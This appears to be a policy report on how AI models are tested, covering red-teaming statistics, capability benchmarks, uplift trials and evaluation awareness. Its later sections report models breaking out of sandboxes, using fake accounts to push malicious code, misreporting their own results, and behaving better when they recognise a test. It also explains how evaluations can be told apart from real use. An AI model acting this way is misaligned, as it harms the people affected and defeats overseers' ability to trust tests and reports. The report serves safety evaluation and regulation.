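Skilled testers can learn more from a single campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts if their method separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a worrying failure rate of 0.1%, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much.

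Now suppose that the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models. Its success rate against dangerous models is still 90%, but a failed campaign now lowers the odds by only a third. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed campaign does not change the odds. Testers therefore have to try the method on reference models, including one known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their red-team method succeeds against them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

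### When trials are not independent

All of these figures assume independent trials, and real test sets seldom meet that condition. Writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 it rises to about 2%. These are approximations, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly for a formal bound.

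Testers can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report did not give the share of those responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users. In adaptive red-teaming, an expert who sends a hundred messages and adjusts each one to the last reply has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without having seen any of the first one's work.

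The assumption can fail completely if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, because 300,000 trials would then sample only its behaviour under test. It also fails when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because thousands of people can copy it, and a failure that had been extremely rare becomes routine until the developer fixes it.

Even a large set of independent prompts supports a bound only for requests like those in the set. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user requests. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Ordinary requests are not attacks, so the test sets might still resemble what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The 3/n bound is therefore best read as what a test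 that found no failures would show if the test were ideal.

### Comparing scores between models

Regulators will want to compare models, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that most comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, partly because researchers define success differently. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The researchers counted the new method as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, but gave the established method only one response per request. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

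Red-teaming prompts may not test what they are labeled as testing. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that another team had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. The other team had reported a success rate above 80% in this category and presented it as a safety problem.

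Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also create a difference where none exists. The expected score is

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both fail half the time. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, which gives a measured failure rate of 46%. It catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors make two equal models look different.

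Comparisons between a company's own models need similar care. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse. If OpenAI built the cyber tests the same way, some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. FAR.AI provides a better basis for comparison because it used identical conditions and a common cost measure, though its ranking still depends on which attacks it tried.

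### What red-teaming leaves out

A red team can prove that a model gave dangerous instructions, but finding out whether the same person could have got them elsewhere takes an uplift study. Red-teaming also cannot measure how often a failure happens in real use, which only usage monitoring can do. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its hardest safety tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose cases that earlier models had handled badly.

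Slow and social harms are hard to fit into the red-teaming format. If a teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months, there may be no single reply that a tester could mark as a failure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-team prompt collections. They found that how these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user.

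Someone also has to decide what counts as harm, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies seldom explain how they do it. Social media firms faced the same decision when they first moderated content, and those that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms to women, racial and ethnic minorities, and other groups with few members on the staff. Gillespie and colleagues also worry about the testers, who may spend their days provoking and reading disturbing material, often as contractors with little protection.

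Finally, red-teaming results show little about how a company acts on them. A team may report a serious flaw and never learn whether managers fixed it or released the model anyway. The public often learns less, since no standard governs what companies must disclose. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises and found that the organisers of only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming is useful, but say that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

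One reply is that these are faults of a narrow version of red-teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the practice began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions and should return to that role. They want teams to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field of use, and to question a system at seven stages, from inception to retirement. For a model that finds software flaws, such a team might ask before training whether the company should build it at all, and later whether customers have enough staff to fix the flaws it finds. Kennedy and colleagues would also include the public, and they cite the research institute Data & Society among those who have urged developers to use more outside testers.

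Wider red-teaming would catch some social harms and bad company decisions that attacks on a model miss. But a team that imagines how a product could hurt people can't say how many it will hurt, and employees who question their employer's plans need protection and someone with authority to listen. Widening the definition of red-teaming would also make it easier for a developer to meet a duty to red-team with the least demanding version. A legislature would do better to require the other kinds of evidence by name, and to specify the target, threat, access, effort and retest for each red-team exercise.

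## Testing what a model can do before release

A capability test measures how far a model can get under favourable conditions. It is useful only if the task resembles a real step towards a real harm, so test design starts with identifying the harm.

### From a feared harm to a test task

Consider a ransomware attack on a hospital by a small criminal gang with no specialists. Testers first list the steps the gang would have to complete. It must find a flaw in software that the hospital exposes to the internet, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine), reach the machines that hold patient records, encrypt the records and collect a ransom. The testers then look for the step where such gangs usually fail for lack of skill. Anyone can look up published flaws, and criminals rent out ransomware, so the bottleneck in this example is writing the exploit. Testing whether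 the model can write a ransom note would not show whether it helps the gang past that bottleneck.

This analysis is called threat modelling or risk modelling. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators need it to turn test results into an assessment of risk.

The next step is to choose a task that stands in for the bottleneck. Testers can't ethically attack a hospital, but they can install old software with a known flaw on an isolated machine and ask the model for a working exploit. In biology, the safe task differs more from the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) suggests accepting a stand-in task only if results on it predict results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. That is a low bar for a decision about catastrophic risk, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain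 unexplained. One stand-in is also rarely enough. AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't rule out dangerous ability in the others.

Testers then elicit the model's best performance and compare it with a human baseline, which has to match the threat. The right comparison is a beginner with a search engine for the gang, and a professional for a model that might attack on its own. The baseline can also change depending on how much time testers give people, whether they let them go online and whether they pay them more for doing well.

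Finally, the score needs a margin of error. For a score p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 40% of 200 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the human baseline has one too. AISI writes its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model. This saves time when release is close and makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

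### Question sets

Question sets need fewer resources than other capability tests. Experts write questions, for example about troubleshooting a virology experiment, and a marking guide. A second model then uses the guide to grade the tested model's answers. AISI checks these automatic graders against scores from human experts. It can run such tests within a few days and finish the quality checks and the report in one to two weeks.

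Scores can rise quickly, as they did on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. In late 2024 the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the set to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 reached 25.2% a couple of months later (Grey and Segerie, *Safety by Measurement*, 2025). By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

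A high score on questions about a dangerous subject is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the model would help a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Frontier models already outperform experts on several biology question sets, yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that such models helped beginners in a laboratory much less than those scores would suggest.

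### Long tasks done by agents

In an agent test, the model receives tools and a goal and works through many steps alone. The simplest cyber version is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a system to read a hidden piece of text. A computer can score it, because the model either reports the right text or doesn't. A cyber range simulates a network of several machines, and the model has to find and complete a chain of attacks, such as the one in the hospital example.

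Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On CyScenarioBench, which resembles a cyber range and counts only complete attacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs in June 2026, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Later that month, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Within four months, Anthropic's next tier down had reached the hacking ability its top model showed in June.

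A test that records only complete attacks doesn't show when a model is getting close to one. ExploitBench therefore awards partial credit. It uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and, for each flaw, grades a model on a progression of 16 capabilities that ends with running arbitrary code.

Agent tests also cover software and research. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR rates each task by how long people need for it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds a set share of the time, usually half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure for METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures second-hand. It reports a horizon of about a working week for models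 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a range that covers almost nine months of progress at the current pace. A legal limit set in hours would therefore invite disputes about the human times used as the baseline.

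Models also have an advantage on tasks that a computer can score, because developers train them on that kind of work. METR's update added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kelly Hong tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

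Poor judgement limits what a model can do alone, but it does less to limit misuse, because a human attacker can supply the judgement and leave the rest to the model. Testing what a person and a model can do together requires human participants.

### Randomised trials of uplift

In an uplift trial, the organisers randomly divide volunteers into groups, let one group use the model, and give everyone the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio:

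uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If somebody succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has created a new danger. In a small trial, this result could easily happen by chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten has about a 50% chance of including nobody who can. They also want the model to attempt the task alone, to reveal when participants are merely passing on its answers.

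Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners eight weeks to teach themselves five laboratory tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

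The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did with the models and five did without:

uplift = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

With so few successes, the interval matters more than the ratio. A standard approximation starts with the error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651

Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.651), or 3.58, gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it, so the trial does not show that they were useless.

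Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of these participants, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It put the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

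The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial too small to detect moderate effects. How large it should have been depends on how much uplift a regulator would tolerate. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about and want a 95% chance of detecting it. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, the textbook formula for a one-sided test gives about 45 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 440 to detect a doubling. The Active Site trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too small to detect a doubling, which would still matter because twice as many people could make a virus.

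The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and a new trial for every release would be slow and expensive. One cheaper option is to run the trial on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave biology beginners written questions and programming tasks, which don't test the manual skill that many people lacked in the laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks. That would require results from many trials, and the Active Site result suggests the predictions could be poor.

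Another design compares a new model with an old one. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design isolates what a new model adds when everyone already has AI. But three successive gains of that size would multiply to 5.8-fold, so a regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor could approve every release and miss the total gain.

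### Why weak tests make models look safe

When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the testers failed to elicit it. Grey and Segerie point out that capability tests, like red-teaming, can confirm a danger but cannot prove its absence. Careless testing therefore makes a model look less capable than it is, which suits a developer that wants to release it.

The number of attempts alone can determine the result. No model had completed AISI's range "Cooling Tower" until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. If the model's true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance that testers would see only failures is 70% with one attempt, about 34% with three, and about 3% with ten.

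| Attempts allowed | Chance of seeing only failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time would probably look incapable after one attempt and almost certainly look dangerous after ten. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If three succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and a model with a 7% success rate would fail all ten attempts about half the time. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone attacking a copy of a program at home can retry all night, while someone inside a hospital's network may set off an alarm on the first mistake.

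To elicit a model's capabilities, AISI's testers also rewrite the instructions, adjust the settings that control how varied the answers are, train the model further on similar tasks, and build software around it that supplies tools and feeds back errors. They remove or bypass safeguards too. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different protections, so a biology or hacking test on Fable alone would partly measure its filters. AISI therefore asks developers for an unprotected version. It also asks to talk with the staff who know the model best.

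Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers improve their set-up on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for the two purposes. The strongest possible elicitation isn't always the relevant one. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, and heavy users did no better than light ones in growing cells. Their results are a fair guide to what untrained people got from models in 2025, but Hong and colleagues caution against reading them as the worst case, since an experienced user or better software could get more out of the same model. A model may also underperform on purpose, which behaviour tests need to address.

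Limited time makes a weak test more dangerous. Under AISI's pilot system, quick automated tests come first, and only a worrying or surprising result leads to expert testing and possibly an uplift trial, which can take several weeks. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but if the quick tests miss a danger, no deeper testing follows. For the most serious harms, a regulator could require the deeper tests whatever the quick ones find.

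### When the test is too easy

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it can do a week of a professional hacker's work, and the hardest task in the test takes a professional one day. A model that solves 10% of the tasks is probably below the regulator's threshold. If a model solves them all, the test is saturated: the model can do tasks that take a professional a day, but it could be on either side of the threshold.

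Epoch AI found that many cyber benchmarks were close to their maximum, which hid a large difference between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in writing exploits. This confused the public debate after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when sceptics pointed out that the two models scored about the same on a range of these benchmarks. The scores were also similar partly because some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the same difficulty, since no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when it released the model. Harder ones, including ExploitBench, appeared soon afterwards.

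A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but the paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of them allow the required kind of attack. A model that solved about 580, or 65%, would therefore have reached the ceiling, although a reader might think it still had much room to improve.

METR (2026) ran into saturation when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on the trend in earlier models, the model's mistakes with nuanced instructions, and information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be right, but it is a forecast, and outsiders can't check it as they could check a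 failed test.

Harder tests take a lot of professional labor to prepare. A baseline in which three professionals each attempt 50 tasks of 40 hours takes 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's working time. The tasks could become too easy for models before the baseline is finished. A developer whose model has saturated every relevant test should therefore assume that the model has the dangerous ability and justify the release on other grounds.

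### Capability results in late 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, use two biological thresholds. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2 covers those relevant to making new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

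Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by having teams use it on research scenarios and asking graders to assess their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

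If the teams had 16 hours, 15 working days implies a speed-up of more than sevenfold. This figure is the graders' estimate rather than a comparison with a control group, so it is weaker evidence than the Active Site trial. The decision on CB-2 rests mainly on the poor quality of the ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have reversed it. This is a serious gap, because a developer that sets the limit after seeing the result can always set it just above that result.

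Whether models can automate AI research is a closer call. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Anthropic had argued in the card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three, which is too uncertain to rule out a doubling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2 crossed its threshold for automated research.

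### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice agree to model how each systemic risk could come about and to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. They can choose methods such as question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies, but they must also run open-ended tests to look for abilities that nobody predicted.

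Under the Code, test results should have internal validity (they reflect the model and not a fault in the set-up) and external validity (they hold outside the test). Other evaluators should be able to reproduce them. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers realistically could, and give it at least the tools it will have in normal use. The developer must give its testers enough access, time, computing power and staff to do this.

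These are the right demands, and the phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise without new legislation. But the Code doesn't specify a number of attempts, a trial size or a passing score. A developer that gave its model only one attempt at each task would have trouble defending the result as state of the art, but the Commission would have to find out about it and challenge the result.

### Intent, access and defences

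Even an excellent capability test covers only part of a risk, because it can't show how many people want to commit a crime. If a model doubles each gang's chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks doubles if the same number of gangs try, and more than doubles if the easier crime attracts new gangs.

The risk also depends on who can use the model. Anthropic lets only approved organisations use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and biomedical work, so far fewer people could misuse it than if the company published the weights. Attackers may also need equipment and supplies. The Active Site trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working in secret would have to build and stock.

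The harm a model can do may depend heavily on society's defences. In May, after Anthropic's partners had begun checking their software with Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI points out that more spending on the search may explain part of the increase. In curl, a data-transfer program that experts had already checked many times, the same model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An attacker with Mythos Preview would have found little to exploit in curl, but probably a great deal in the software of a hospital that hadn't installed an update for years.

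## Testing how a model behaves when it may recognise the test

A model can also harm a hospital when nobody is using it to attack one. Suppose a technician asks a model to repair the hospital's backup system overnight, and the model bypasses an access restriction to finish the job. A capability test can show that the model is able to do this, but a behaviour test is needed to find out whether it would. The result of the behaviour test may be misleading if the model realises that the hospital in the test is simulated.

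### Why ability and conduct need separate tests

Grey and Segerie distinguish a model's tendencies, which they call "propensities", from its capabilities. A very capable model may almost never break a rule unprompted, and a less capable one may often try and fail.

A good behaviour result also means little without a test of whether the model is able to get around the restriction. A model that can't will appear to comply, but a more capable successor may get around it.

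### Building a behaviour test

Designers start with the tendency they want to measure, such as working around a restriction to finish a task. They give the model an ordinary assignment, like repairing a backup, and add a conflict. The repair needs a password, the only one available belongs to an administrator, and the instructions forbid using other people's accounts. The model can stop and ask or use the password. The password has to work and the instructions have to be clear, or the test will measure incompetence or confusion.

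A model can act differently each time, so one run shows little. Fifty runs of the backup scenario would show how often the model misbehaves in that scenario, but not in others. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's behaviour audit used about 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. With about two sessions per scenario, an audit can find many kinds of misbehaviour but can't estimate precisely how often any one of them occurs.

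The designers should write the scoring rule before the runs. Using the password is a failure and asking for permission is a pass, but the rule must also cover a model that uses the password and then admits it. Scorers need to check what the model did, because its own account may be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) at first suspected that an automatic grader was wrongly marking Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating, but found on closer inspection that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

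Finally, a comparison condition repeats the scenario with one thing changed. The designers can let the model use the administrator's account to learn whether it can do the repair at all, or remove the overnight deadline to learn how much time pressure matters.

### Results for recent models

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is negligible, and detecting it reliably would take about 120,000 scenarios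 per model.

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

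Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a behaviour test). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

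### How much evidence a recognised test provides

Suppose a model recognises 96% of its tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them. Evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no failures. The 3/n rule for clean red-teaming results would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 0.3%. But only 40 of the runs show how the model acts when it believes the situation is real, and for those the upper bound is 3/40, or about 7.5%.

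| Share of tests recognised | Informative runs in 1,000 | Upper bound on the harm rate | Runs needed for a 0.3% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% | 2,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 1.5% | 5,000 |
| 96% | 40 | 7.5% | 25,000 |

This illustrates the worst case, and the AISI result doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 fits it. A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and suspicion doesn't prove that the model changed its conduct. If it would have acted the same way without the suspicion, all 1,000 runs count.

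The calculation also depends on how often the model treats real sessions as possible tests. If it did so in 90% of them too, its good behaviour would carry over to those sessions, and the bound on harm in real use would be a tenth of 7.5%, or 0.75%. Recognition weakens the evidence only to the extent that the model can tell tests from real use. Some models apparently can tell them apart. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real use, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

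### Whether suspicion changes conduct

Researchers can measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is in a test and comparing the results with runs where it isn't told. Peralice did this with an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rates for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% without the line and 53% with it.

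Without the line, the newer model cheated about 1.7 times less often than the older one, compared with almost eight times less often when the line was included. A regulator who used only the labelled version would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the line because it had looked the most telling in earlier experiments. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, but a further check supports them. Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws that a model could exploit, even though it had almost never cheated in most of the purpose-built traps.

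OpenAI found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' decisions in long tasks where the model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. A model that treats a test as a measure of speed, for instance, may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

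Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more dangerous. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other developers.

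In four other incidents, testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that did not cover the AISI incident and found no other case as serious.

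The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model and on what it takes the test to be about, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding a standard margin to every score. As Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, evaluators should still treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real, because the model can make the same mistake in use.

### Realistic scenarios and replayed work

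The most obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real work. *Evaluation Awareness*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that clear cases of stated suspicion came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as telling the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and from scenarios that openly suggested a test. Replacing these with something like the hospital backup should reduce suspicion. Developers would have to keep making tests more realistic as models get better at detecting small inconsistencies.

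Realism has limits, though. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that the internet and the people were simulated, even when they were real. A test with access to real systems can also harm the people who own them, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Making a scenario ordinary enough to be convincing may also remove the temptation that the test depends on.

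Evaluators can also replay real work, which makes the prompts as realistic as possible. They take a record of an actual session, give the new model the same request or the same history up to a decision, and watch what it does next. According to a wiki page titled *claude mythos preview*, Anthropic replayed a week of real coding prompts from inside the company before it let its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" as one of the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

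Replay also has weaknesses. Once the new model does something the old one didn't, the evaluators have to invent the computer's response, and an implausible response may let the model recognise the test. They also need permission to use people's records. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary work. If one session in 100,000 contains a dangerous situation, a replay of 10,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including one.

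Anthropic's experience supports this caution. The replay was one of about a dozen checks that the company ran within 24 hours. The checks missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that long tasks on a network were hard to test in that time. More time would probably help, but some conduct will still appear only in real use.

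### Comparing suspecting and unsuspecting runs

Evaluators can also sort finished runs by whether the model suspected a test, then compare failure rates. Suppose the model fails in 2 of 1,000 runs, and both failures are among the 40 in which it suspected nothing. If suspicion made no difference, the chance of that would be

(40/1,000) × (39/999) ≈ 0.0016

or about 1 in 640. Two failures in 1,000 would look excellent in a summary, but the rate in unsuspecting runs is 5%.

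A comparison like this takes almost no extra work, but it can mislead. A model may be most suspicious in the scenarios with the strongest temptations, which would produce more failures anyway. The comparison could then make suspicion appear to increase failures when it had no effect, or hide a real reduction in failures. An experiment that changes only the model's belief, as Peralice's did, avoids this problem. However, an explicit announcement may not have the same effect as a suspicion the model forms on its own.

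Anthropic already collects much of the data needed to measure the effect of evaluation awareness. In its November audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card includes almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

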